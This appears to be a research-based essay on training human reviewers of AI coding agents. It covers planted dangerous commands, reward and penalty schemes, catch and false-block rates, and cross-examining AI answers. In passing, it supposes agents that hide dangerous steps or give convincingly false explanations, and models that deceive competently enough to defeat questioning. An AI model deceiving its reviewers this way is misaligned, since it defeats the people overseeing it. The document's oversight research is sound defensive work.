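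Both videos then show Jack refusing a fake message from a colleague and accepting a genuine attachment he had almost discarded. He makes mistakes at first because viewers might have found a flawless employee paranoid. Next, the videos list the clues that distinguish justified from unjustified attachments. Participants then took a quiz, with an explanation after every answer, and watched a short introduction to the dialogs before starting work.

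New participants first used ordinary Thunderbird, then watched one of the videos and used the matching version of the program. The table shows the share of unjustified attachments they refused in that version, alongside the results without a video.

| | Without a video | With a video |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, learning phase | 80% (12 people) | 92% (12 people) |
| Rewards, maintenance phase | 85% (11 people) | 95% (12 people) |
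| Penalties | 73% (7 people) | 95% (8 people) |

With a video, rewards and penalties produced about the same catch rate. In the punished group, the average number of unjustified attachments opened fell from 5.75 to 0.375 out of 8. Five of the eight participants opened none, so they became more careful without receiving a penalty. The group's average willingness to recommend the system was 3.1, compared with 1.9 in the earlier punished group, but most of these ratings came from people who had been threatened with penalties and never received one.

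These results don't show that seeing Jack rewarded or penalised improved people's decisions, because the videos also taught them which clues to look for and the quiz let them practise. In the punishment experiment, the auditors' notice had also improved and now explained why a particular attachment posed an unjustified risk. To isolate the effect of the rewards and penalties, a researcher would need another group to watch Jack make the same decisions without them, then take the same quiz.

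The advantage of the rewarding video was statistically significant in the learning phase but not in the maintenance phase. Villamarín Salomón concluded that the video speeds up learning but that its advantage later disappears. With about a dozen people in each group, though, a real difference in the maintenance phase could easily have gone undetected. The advantage in the learning phase depends heavily on the one person in the no-video group who opened 8 of 10 unjustified attachments. Without that person, the group's catch rate was 85%, compared with 92% for the group that saw the video.

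A company could use the same approach to train reviewers of coding agents at little cost. New reviewers might watch an experienced colleague almost approve a command, notice that it sends a file to an unfamiliar server, and refuse it. They should also see the colleague approve a strange-looking command that turns out to be necessary, because otherwise they may learn that good reviewers refuse anything unusual.

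### Why correct approvals need a reward too

Any scheme that rewards only the refusal of dangerous actions encourages reviewers to refuse more of everything. The rough d' of 0.78 calculated earlier from Anthropic's figures shows how expensive this could become. It combined a catch rate of 13.6% with a false-block rate of 3%. Suppose a bonus for each dangerous command caught raises the catch rate to 50%, but reviewers remain equally bad at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. Since z(0.50) is 0:

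0.78 = 0 − z(false-block rate)

z(false-block rate) = −0.78

false-block rate ≈ 22%

A reviewer who sees 50 prompts a day would go from 1.5 needless refusals a day to about 11. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous, she would make around 260 additional needless refusals for each additional dangerous command she catches. That could be worthwhile where a single command might destroy a hospital's records, but on most projects people would probably turn the prompts off. To reach a 50% catch rate without increasing needless refusals, reviewers would need a d' of 1.88. A bonus alone doesn't teach them how to recognise danger.

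Penalties for missed dangers also encourage people to refuse everything, because that is the surest way to avoid being penalized. Villamarín Salomón worried that punished users might start rejecting even justified risks, but he found no sign of it. However, his first punished group made only 14 decisions about justified attachments, so even with no refusals among them, the true rate of wrongly refusing such attachments could have been as high as 19%.

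His reward program dealt with the problem by also praising people for opening justified attachments. The mix of cases matters as much as the rule. Almost every action in ordinary work is safe, so a company that rewarded all correct decisions equally would mostly reward careless approval.

The formula for the best criterion, used earlier to explain the effects of rare danger, can also show which behaviour a reward scheme favours. The table gives the results for a reviewer with a d' of 0.78 who wants to earn as much as possible.

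| Share of rewarded cases that are dangerous | Reward for a catch relative to a correct approval | Catch rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Only catches earn a reward | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | Equal | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | About 6.6 times as much | 50% | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | Equal | 65% | 35% |

Real people don't calculate like this, but their behaviour may drift in the same direction as they learn what gets rewarded. In the test by Di Nocera and Tempestini, someone who called every email harmless would have been right 63 times out of 90 and earned the password-free emails six times, compared with nine for a perfect performance. The participant's d' rose, so she evidently did more than this, but she could have earned most of the rewards without trying.

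An employer can usually reward correct decisions only on planted cases, because nobody knows the right answer for most ordinary prompts. This lets the employer choose the mix of safe and dangerous cases. An equal mix would stop people earning much by always giving the same answer, but might also make them too suspicious during ordinary work. The mix matters less when reviewers have a higher d', a measure of how well they distinguish dangerous cases from safe ones. With a d' of 3 and an equal mix, the best strategy catches 93% of the dangerous cases and blocks 7% of the safe ones. Rewards therefore work best alongside training that improves people's ability to recognise danger.

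The safe cases also need to be difficult. If every planted safe command is a routine test and every dangerous one deletes a database, reviewers can earn the full reward without learning anything useful. Some safe commands should look alarming, such as one that deletes a large temporary folder, and some dangerous ones should look routine.

### Punishment and the reporting of mistakes

Reviewers who approve something harmful are often the first to notice the mistake. If they report it at once, the team may be able to cancel a stolen password before anyone uses it, but fear of a penalty gives them a reason to keep quiet.

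In an invented example, reviewers at a company make 20 harmful approvals a year and report 60% of them, so 8 remain hidden. After the company introduces fines, harmful approvals fall by half, to 10, but reviewers report only 10% of them, so 9 remain hidden. Because reported incidents have fallen from 12 to 1, the managers would think the fines had been a great success, although hidden incidents had increased.

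Research in hospitals and aviation suggests that people may hide mistakes if they expect to be blamed. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, expected hospital teams with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer medication errors. Instead, those teams had higher recorded error rates. She concluded that their members were probably more willing to discuss mistakes. The finding is a correlation from a small number of teams, so it doesn't prove that blame caused the others to hide errors. But it shows why an employer shouldn't treat a low number of reports as evidence of safety.

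Aviation authorities in the United States have tried to remove the incentive to hide mistakes. Pilots and other staff can report safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator waives some penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Such a system collects many reports, but because reporting is voluntary, they can't be used to determine how many mistakes people still hide.

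The experiments on email penalties could not detect this kind of concealment. The program could already identify the dangerous attachments and recorded every decision, so participants had nothing to report and no way to hide a mistake. An employer knows much less about a developer's ordinary approvals. If she discovers days later that a command she approved sent customer data to the wrong server, her report may be the only warning the company gets.

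Villamarín Salomón recommends punishing only people whose behaviour doesn't improve with redesigned dialogs or rewards. He suggests that an employer could first take back part of an earlier bonus, and suspend access only if the person still refused to improve. Di Nocera and Tempestini also don't rule out penalties, pointing out that encouraging safe driving doesn't remove the need for fines.

Punishment would discourage reporting less if the employer treated careless answers to planted cases differently from real mistakes. Reviewers who repeatedly answered planted cases carelessly might lose some privileges, since the employer already knows about those answers and doesn't need anyone to report them. Reviewers who promptly reported real mistakes would face no penalty and might even be rewarded. They would still have to believe this promise, and a single manager who broke it could undo years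 of openness.

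## Do planted test cases keep reviewers alert?

Planted cases can help people find rare dangers, at least in laboratory searches where the planted targets look like the real ones and people see dozens of them in one sitting. Two large workplace trials of simulated phishing were less encouraging. Each sent employees eight test emails over many months and showed a training page to people who fell for one. In one trial the page helped very little, and in the other the group that could see it fell for more emails than the group that couldn't.

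Planted cases let an employer reward correct decisions and measure how often reviewers catch dangerous outputs. They also expose reviewers to such cases more often and allow immediate feedback, which ordinary work seldom provides. Measurement and training can conflict, because training only works if reviewers learn from the planted cases, and that learning makes the cases a poorer measure of their ordinary behaviour.

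### Measuring the catch rate

Airports plant test cases with threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts a prerecorded image of a gun, bomb or other threat into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener flags the threat, the software immediately shows that it was planted. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), many countries require airports to use TIP, and screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take remedial training.

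A few planted cases reveal little about one person. Suppose a reviewer of AI commands would catch 13.6% of dangerous ones in the long run, the rate in Anthropic's controlled study. If she sees 50 planted commands, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is:

1.96 × √(0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 50) = 0.095

Her score would usually fall between about 4% and 23%. At one planted command a day, her employer would need ten working weeks to get even this rough an estimate.

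Monthly scores are even less reliable. Suppose an employer plants ten commands a month and expects reviewers to catch at least four. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 50% would fail about one month in six by chance, while one whose true rate is 30% would pass about one month in three. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) therefore recommends pooling results before judging a screener. It also recommends a large library of threats representative of what screeners are supposed to find, since a screener's score on planted guns is a poor predictor of how well they would detect explosives.

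Testing a training method takes more people than most teams have. Suppose a team wants to know whether training raises the catch rate from 13.6% to 25%, and each reviewer sees one planted command. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, each group needs about this many reviewers:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.136 × 0.864 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.136)² ≈ 184

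A slightly stricter version of the formula gives 187, so 190 per group is a sensible target. Showing each reviewer ten commands reduces the number of reviewers needed, but by less than a factor of ten, because careful reviewers tend to be careful every time. If the correlation between one reviewer's answers is 0.2, the team needs 2.8 times as many answers, or about 54 reviewers in each group.

Planted dangerous commands measure only the catch rate. To calculate d', a team also needs the false-block rate, which it can estimate from the share of ordinary prompts that a reviewer rejects.

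All of this assumes that reviewers can't recognise the planted cases. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, point out that some TIP images look artificial, which could undermine the method. Suppose a reviewer recognises 30% of planted commands as tests and rejects them all, but catches only 13.6% of the rest. Her score would be:

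0.30 + 0.70 × 0.136 = 0.395

A reviewer can recognize a planted command if it is unrelated to the agent's current task or contradicts the explanation the agent has just written. If she catches 40% of planted commands this way but is as careless about real ones as before, her employer would wrongly believe that she catches 40% of dangerous commands.

### Making danger less rare

People become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, so adding more targets might make them more willing again. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping volunteers find rare targets, such as forcing them to respond more slowly or having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one method raised the detection rate.

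That method was a short burst of frequent targets in the middle of the task. The volunteers were looking for knives and guns, and half of the images in the burst contained one. After each answer, the computer circled any target in red and told the volunteer whether they had found it. Volunteers got no feedback on the rest of the images, where targets were rare, but they found more of the targets there too. They also raised more false alarms, so at least part of the improvement came from being more willing to report a target.

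Becker and colleagues tested whether planted cases work as well scattered through a task as they do in a single burst. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among shapes resembling the letter L. One ordinary display in ten contained a T, and the students got no feedback on these displays. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback to the 250 ordinary ones. Some students saw the extra displays in a single burst, with a T in half of them, and others saw them scattered through the task, with a T in every one. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the extra displays, and neither method was clearly better. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

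The students' gains did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers never planted. In a second experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os, and the same was true the other way round. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often, but didn't inspect more shapes before giving up, which may explain the result.

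If all the planted commands delete files, a reviewer of AI agents may learn to look for deletions and still miss a command that sends a password to an unfamiliar server. Becker and colleagues think that varied examples from one category, such as different kinds of weapon, might help people find other members of it, but they did not test this. To test it with reviewers, a team would have to plant many kinds of dangerous command and check whether reviewers catch kinds it had never planted.

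The proportion of planted cases in these experiments was also very high. In the scattered version, one display in six was planted, which raised the share containing a target from 10% to 25%. A reviewer who sees 50 ordinary prompts a day would need ten planted ones added to match that proportion.

The formula used earlier to find the best criterion when danger is rare also shows how so many planted cases might affect her judgement. The table assumes a d' of 2.12, one dangerous prompt for every 500 ordinary ones, and a reviewer who treats every miss, planted or real, as 100 times worse than a needless block.

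| Planted dangerous prompts per day | Share of all prompts that are dangerous | Catch rate | False-block rate | Safe prompts blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 500 | 62% | 3.5% | About 2 |
| 1 | 1 in 46 | 92% | 25% | About 12 |
| 10 | 1 in 6 | 99% | 64% | About 32 |

Real reviewers would probably react less strongly than the students did. The students raised few false alarms because anyone who looks directly at a T can see what it is, but a command can still be ambiguous after a careful reading. When commands are ambiguous, planting dangerous ones more often may mainly lead reviewers to refuse more commands needlessly.

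Feedback on ordinary work could have the opposite effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other objects. This shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. However, experiments with and without this feedback also differed in other ways, and the smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias.

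If the explanation is right, a program that confirmed every harmless approval would teach reviewers to approve. Feedback on planted cases avoids this if enough of them are dangerous. An employer should therefore reward correct approvals only on planted safe cases and give no feedback on ordinary approvals.

Feedback may not be essential, though. In a fourth experiment, Becker and colleagues gave feedback to about half of the 81 participants. Planted targets improved detection of the more frequently planted letter in both groups. People who received feedback found more targets overall (75% compared with 68%), but the researchers found no reliable difference in how much the planted targets helped each group. Some of the gap in overall detection may have existed anyway or carried over between parts of the experiment. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback because, without it, a planted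 target that someone misses can't change how common they think targets are.

There is less public evidence from real airports. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted TIP compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system may improve their training or staffing at the same time, which could also raise detection rates. QinetiQ claims better motivation and vigilance in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, but it is the contractor that supports the British scheme. Performance data on TIP are classified, so outsiders can't easily check such claims.

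*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases into a simulated screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. The inserted cases may still have had an effect, since a second reader is a demanding standard. For the most dangerous agent actions, a second reviewer may be a better use of an employer's money than planted cases.

### A lesson after a failed phishing test

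Many organisations test employees by sending them fake phishing emails. In embedded training, people who click the link land on a page that explains their mistake. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied eight monthly campaigns at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The organisation had randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, in a general version or one based on the email that had fooled them.

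On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, which was just under 14%. After adjustment for the type of email and other factors, their odds of failing were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). The effect is probably real but too small to matter much. A team testing reviewers of AI outputs would need about 6,700 people per group, with one planted command each, to detect a 1.7-point rise from a catch rate of 13.6%.

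The choice of email affected the click rate far more than the training did. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook account, compared with 30.8% for one about vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation message in January and the Outlook message in June would see its click rate fall by 94% even if nobody had learned anything. To measure the effect of training, it would have to send the same messages to an untrained group.

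Employees also received very little training. The four trained groups clicked 15,332 times over the eight months, about once per person, and completed the lesson after only 24% of those clicks, or roughly one completed lesson for every four employees. More than half of the visits to the training page ended within ten seconds.

People who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who had received one but not finished it. Completing a page of advice was not linked to lower odds, and Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the exercise itself taught people something. However, finishing the exercise required answering every question, while finishing the page took only a click. The researchers acknowledge that the people who finished the exercise may simply have been more conscientious.

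Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, found that phishing training seemed to do harm. Over 15 months, a large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. In a randomly chosen half, employees who took a dangerous action, such as entering a password, then saw an optional training page with advice, a video and quizzes. This half took 2,730 dangerous actions (about 4.6% of the emails), compared with 2,155 (about 3.7%) in the other half.

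The published totals leave some doubt about whether the page caused the difference. Nobody saw it before a first dangerous action, so about the same number of people in each half, roughly 1,870, should have taken at least one. On that assumption, the untrained half took about 280 further dangerous actions and the trained half about 860, three times as many. Yet the number of people who clicked on two or more emails was only 24% higher in the trained half (801 compared with 647). The trained half may have included more people who were susceptible from the start, which would make the page look more harmful than it was.

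Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. Among employees who remembered it in a later questionnaire, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative. A reviewer who learns that a dangerous command was only a test could similarly conclude that someone else is dealing with the real ones.

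In a follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain and other colleagues found a small benefit from embedded training. But as Ho and colleagues report, people who received only an email warning of consequences for future failures did just as well. Most of the benefit may come from the reminder that phishing exists rather than from the lesson. Making the training compulsory or adding positive incentives did not make the training more effective.

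Confirming correct reports looked more promising in the 15-month study. Half of the employees received confirmation when they reported a malicious email, while the others heard back only when the email they reported was harmless. People who received confirmation went on to report more emails. But that group included only people who had reported at least one malicious email, while the comparison group also included people whose reports had all been wrong. The way the researchers formed the groups therefore explains part of the result.

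### Why similar methods gave different results

The laboratory and workplace studies differed in almost every respect that could affect learning.

| | Becker and colleagues, first experiment | Ho and colleagues | Lain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cases per person | 50 in one session | 8, one in each monthly campaign | 8 in 15 months |
| Who received feedback | Everyone, after every planted case | Only people who clicked | Only people in the trained half who took a dangerous action |
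| Attention to the feedback | The display stayed on screen for 3 seconds | Over half of the visits lasted under 10 seconds | People could close the page |
| Later test cases | The same letter | Mostly different emails | Different emails |

A few test emails hardly change how common phishing seems to someone who receives thousands of messages a year. The students, by contrast, saw a planted case every few displays, and the researchers measured the benefit within the same session. Neither method has shown that a moderate number of planted cases keeps people alert for months.

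The students' feedback also took almost no effort to use. A red circle showed them what they had missed, and the next display appeared only after three seconds. Employees who clicked on a test email got a page of advice when they wanted to do something else, so most of them left the page. Reviewers of AI commands could get feedback more like the red circle. After a planted command, the program could highlight the few characters that made it dangerous and explain in one sentence what they would have done.

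Embedded phishing training teaches only the people who click on a test email. In a typical UC San Diego campaign, about 90% of recipients didn't click and so received no training, though some probably hadn't noticed the email. Hundreds of people avoided seven test emails and then fell for the eighth. The method can punish bad decisions but never reinforces good ones, so a reviewer who refuses a planted command should be told that she was right.

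If people get feedback only after mistakes, a test email that fools 2% of them teaches the other 98% nothing. If an email fools nearly everyone, people may feel that the company tricked them and dismiss the feedback. Giving feedback after correct decisions too makes easy cases more useful, because it can teach people which detail to look for next time.

Neither workplace trial measured how often people fell for real phishing, although the 15-month study counted their reports of it. Employees may have learned to recognise the company's tests without becoming safer, or become safer in ways the tests didn't capture. In the 15-month study, some simulated emails carried a warning that they looked suspicious, but the company didn't add this warning to suspicious emails from outside. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that employees could have learned that a warning meant a test.

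### Planted errors in labelling and code

Companies that pay people to label data for machine learning often mix in items with known answers, sometimes called gold questions. They use the results to decide whose work to accept and who needs more instruction. Rejecting the weaker labellers' work can improve the data even if nobody becomes more careful. If half of the labellers are 95% accurate and half are 75% accurate, removing the weaker half raises average accuracy from 85% to 95%. Showing that gold questions keep labellers alert would require comparing the same people's work on other items with and without gold questions mixed in.

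Software engineers have used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain in a program, an idea that Harlan Mills proposed in the 1970s. Suppose a team plants 20 errors, and reviewers find 10 of them along with 8 real ones. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found half of them:

estimated real errors = 8 × 20 ÷ 10 = 16

About 8 real errors would then remain. But planted errors are often easier to find. Reviewers might catch 80% of the planted errors and only 39% of the real ones, the rate at which programmers fixed silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. If they found 8 real errors, the team would estimate a total of 10 and expect 2 to remain. The true total would be about 20, with about 12 remaining.

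In the same study, programmers fixed more silent defects right after a task with failing tests, so a planted error might also make reviewers look harder for a short time. But the numbers were tiny, and the effect might not last through a single uneventful task.

A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to receive planted commands with feedback, planted commands without feedback, or no planted commands. Some weeks later, all three groups would review the same dangerous commands, including kinds not used before. If only the first group improved, the feedback would matter. If the first two groups improved equally, seeing dangerous commands more often would be the more likely explanation.

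### Planting cases safely

A planted action must never be able to run. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the displayed text. A company could go further and show the planted command as plain text in a separate prompt, where either button only brings up the feedback. "Allow from now on" must not create a real permission. The agent shouldn't receive the planted text, because it might act on it. A curious reviewer could copy the command into a terminal, so it should refer only to servers and folders that don't exist, though an observant reviewer might recognise the test from that. Planted defects in code need a technical block that prevents anyone from merging them.

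Reviewers could also mistake real threats for tests. If an employer plants one dangerous command a day and a real one appears every ten days, 10 of every 11 dangerous commands are tests. A reviewer who knows this might refuse a command, assume it was planted, and not report it. To prevent this, the program should announce each test immediately after her decision and never before. If she refuses a dangerous command and no announcement appears, she should treat it as a real incident.

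Mistaking a planted case for a real attack can waste other people's time. During the 15-month phishing study, the company cancelled a simulated message from its chief executive because it had caused confusion. A planted command that appeared to copy a customer database could set off an urgent investigation. Someone on the security team therefore needs a list of the planted cases, so that one phone call can resolve a false alarm.

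Staff reactions to simulated phishing vary. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees welcomed the tests as a chance to learn, but the interviews were voluntary and may have attracted people with favourable views. Other studies they cite found that employees felt stressed, tired and less confident in their ability to cope. Open-source developers reacted far more angrily in 2021, when the Linux kernel's maintainers barred contributions from the University of Minnesota. The dispute began when researchers there sent deliberately flawed code without the maintainers' consent.

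Reviewers are more likely to accept planted cases if they know in advance that some will appear, what they are for and who will see the results. UC San Diego Health promised employees that their results would not affect their jobs. An employer who makes that promise can't use a monthly score to discipline people, and a score based on ten commands would be too unreliable for that anyway.

Lying to reviewers about their results would be a worse mistake. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that false feedback can reduce misses of rare targets. In an earlier experiment of this kind, researchers told people they had missed targets that were never there. Developers would probably soon catch an employer who tried this, because they can look up what a command did.

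Planted cases also take time. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds reading each case and 30 seconds on the feedback, one case a day takes about three hours over 220 working days. Ten a day, the rate that matches the students' experiment, would take about 30 hours, plus the effort of returning to her own work 2,200 times.

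## Does instruction or practice on AI errors improve review?

Practice on real errors can make people check an automated system more often, but it may help only with the kind of error they practised on. Warning people that the system makes mistakes does little by itself. People who have learned how to question an AI have still done worse than if they had accepted its answers, at least on subjects they knew little about.

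Planted cases teach reviewers while they work, but an employer can also prepare them beforehand. It might tell a new reviewer of coding agents that agents sometimes delete the wrong folder, or teach her to read the folder's path before approving any deletion. It might also have her practise on a copy of a project until she sees an agent delete the wrong folder.

### Hearing about failures and meeting them

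Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared a warning with direct experience. They trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, a decision aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks, so checking the aid left less time for those.

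The students first practised finding and managing faults by hand. On a second day, the researchers told everyone that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly for one group. For the other group, it missed two, and the experimenter gave these students feedback on how well they had detected faults themselves.

Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth and last.

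| | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Only 23 students remained in the analysis. The percentages for the first missed fault match 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other, so two students seem to be missing from that count. Even with so few students, chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

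Students who had received only the warning caught up after a single failure. Reviewers of AI outputs can't count on learning this way. In the simulation, an unrepaired fault soon pushed the system far outside its normal range, so the student had a good chance of discovering it. A reviewer who lets an agent leak a password may never find out. Practice beforehand is therefore most valuable where failures on the job stay hidden.

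The practice did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had been more thorough, checking 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading that would have proved it wrong, so telling those students to check more would not have helped.

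Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which some people saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during practice. These people later verified the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they did not check the system more often while the aid was silent. Together, the two experiments suggest that people learned which function of the aid was unreliable and kept trusting the other.

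This is sensible behaviour, but it makes training harder to design. A coding agent can include a dangerous step without drawing attention to it, or explain convincingly that a folder is unused when it isn't. Reviewers who practise only on the first kind of failure may still believe the false explanation. As with planted cases, practice should therefore include every kind of failure the employer wants reviewers to catch, and the test afterwards should include some kinds that practice left out.

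*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) reports an experiment that varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether they had already seen it fail once. Failures affected people more than trouble-free use did. This suggests that a short training session showing reviewers AI errors could help, though the effect could fade if they then see thousands of harmless prompts.

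These results are compatible with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review in which Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Practice made students much less likely to overlook the first fault the aid missed, but about three quarters of them still followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong.

### Teaching people to cross-examine an AI

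An employer could instead teach reviewers how to question an AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people such a lesson as part of research on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four.

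Participants first worked through a tutorial, which took about 18 minutes. It explained that the assistant was usually but not always right, and tested whether they had understood. It also taught them several ways to expose a mistake. They could ask for specific facts before asking for an answer, or ask the assistant about each answer in a separate true-or-false question. They could also reset the conversation and ask again, because the assistant tended to defend any mistake it had already made. The tutorial suggested resetting the conversation after a long explanation and quizzing the assistant on the individual facts.

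Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before they talked to the model to 71% afterwards. If they had accepted all of the model's answers, they would have scored 75%. We can work out the source of this gap from the published figures.

| | Model's own answer wrong | Model's own answer right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 192 | 576 | 768 |
| Participant ended with the correct answer | 72 | About 473 | About 545 |
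| Correct if participants always accepted the model's answer | 0 | 576 | 576 |

Participants corrected 72 wrong answers but rejected or stayed undecided about roughly 100 right ones. If we treat these as a catch rate of 37.5% and a false-block rate of about 18%, d' is only about 0.6. Everyone took the tutorial, so we can't tell from this study whether people would have done worse without it.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer although the model's answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant had clicked the wrong button, already known the answer, broken the rules by looking it up, or learned nothing useful. The questioning seems to have worked in the remaining 40, which make up 21% of the questions the model got wrong. These participants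 got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or did both.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions. The best imitation scored 84.9%, compared with 75% for the model alone. It was based on a participant who had held unusually long conversations, and the researchers think the extra steps mainly gave the model more chances to correct itself. Both techniques rely on the model being inconsistent, so they would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives competently.

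An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging, and several of the tutorial's tips came from it. Participants working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works well for a quiz, but it shows little about whether people can catch errors in a subject they don't know.

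### Relying less on wrong answers or on all answers

Training that makes people more sceptical can lead them to use fewer good answers as well as fewer bad ones. In the same study, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. Psychologists have long asked people to consider the opposite view in this way to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs.

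Seeing both arguments made participants less willing to follow the model. On average, talking to it multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 among participants who hadn't seen the arguments. The researchers found no clear evidence that this caution was greater when the model was wrong. Participants who saw both arguments were right more often when the model was wrong, but this comes from an unplanned analysis. Overall they scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not reliable.

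People who saw both arguments also gave slightly worse probability estimates. Their Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome (lower is better), was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others. People who confidently trusted the model did well on this measure because it was usually right.

Whether extra scepticism pays depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much its mistakes cost. Compared with accepting everything, a reviewer's rejections do more good than harm if:

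catch rate ÷ false-block rate > (safe cases per dangerous case) ÷ (cost of a miss relative to a false block)

In the study, the model gave three right answers for every wrong one, and all mistakes counted equally. Participants who rejected 18% of the right answers therefore had to catch more than 54% of the wrong ones to do better than accepting every answer, but they caught 37.5%. If the model were right 95% of the time, the share of wrong answers caught would have to be more than 19 times the share of right answers rejected.

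Security decisions are different because a miss can do so much harm. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous and a miss does 100 times as much harm as a needless block, the catch rate only has to be about five times the false-block rate for review to do more good than harm. The steady reviewer in the earlier invented example, with a catch rate of 80% and a false-block rate of 10%, easily meets that threshold. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 13.6%, and if their false-block rate was 3%, which is only our guess, they fall just short.

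A short lesson in AI literacy can fail to help people reject an AI's errors. In 2025 Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru randomly assigned some high-school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it. All the students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, some of which were wrong. The lesson did not clearly reduce how often students adopted wrong suggestions, and it made them ignore more of the correct ones.

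Calibration training is meant to match people's trust in an AI to its ability and their own. In 2023, Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju tested a tutorial that showed people where an AI's advice was wrong. It helped people who had overrated their own ability and had been rejecting too much good advice, but it may have made matters worse for people who had underrated themselves. An employer who gives every reviewer the same lesson could therefore improve some reviewers' judgement and harm others'. Measuring each reviewer's catch rate and false-block rate beforehand would show who needs which correction.

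### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

The people in the first study had only about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers who had already satisfactorily completed a short version of the task. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 questions from similar fields. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, and the freelancers too knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

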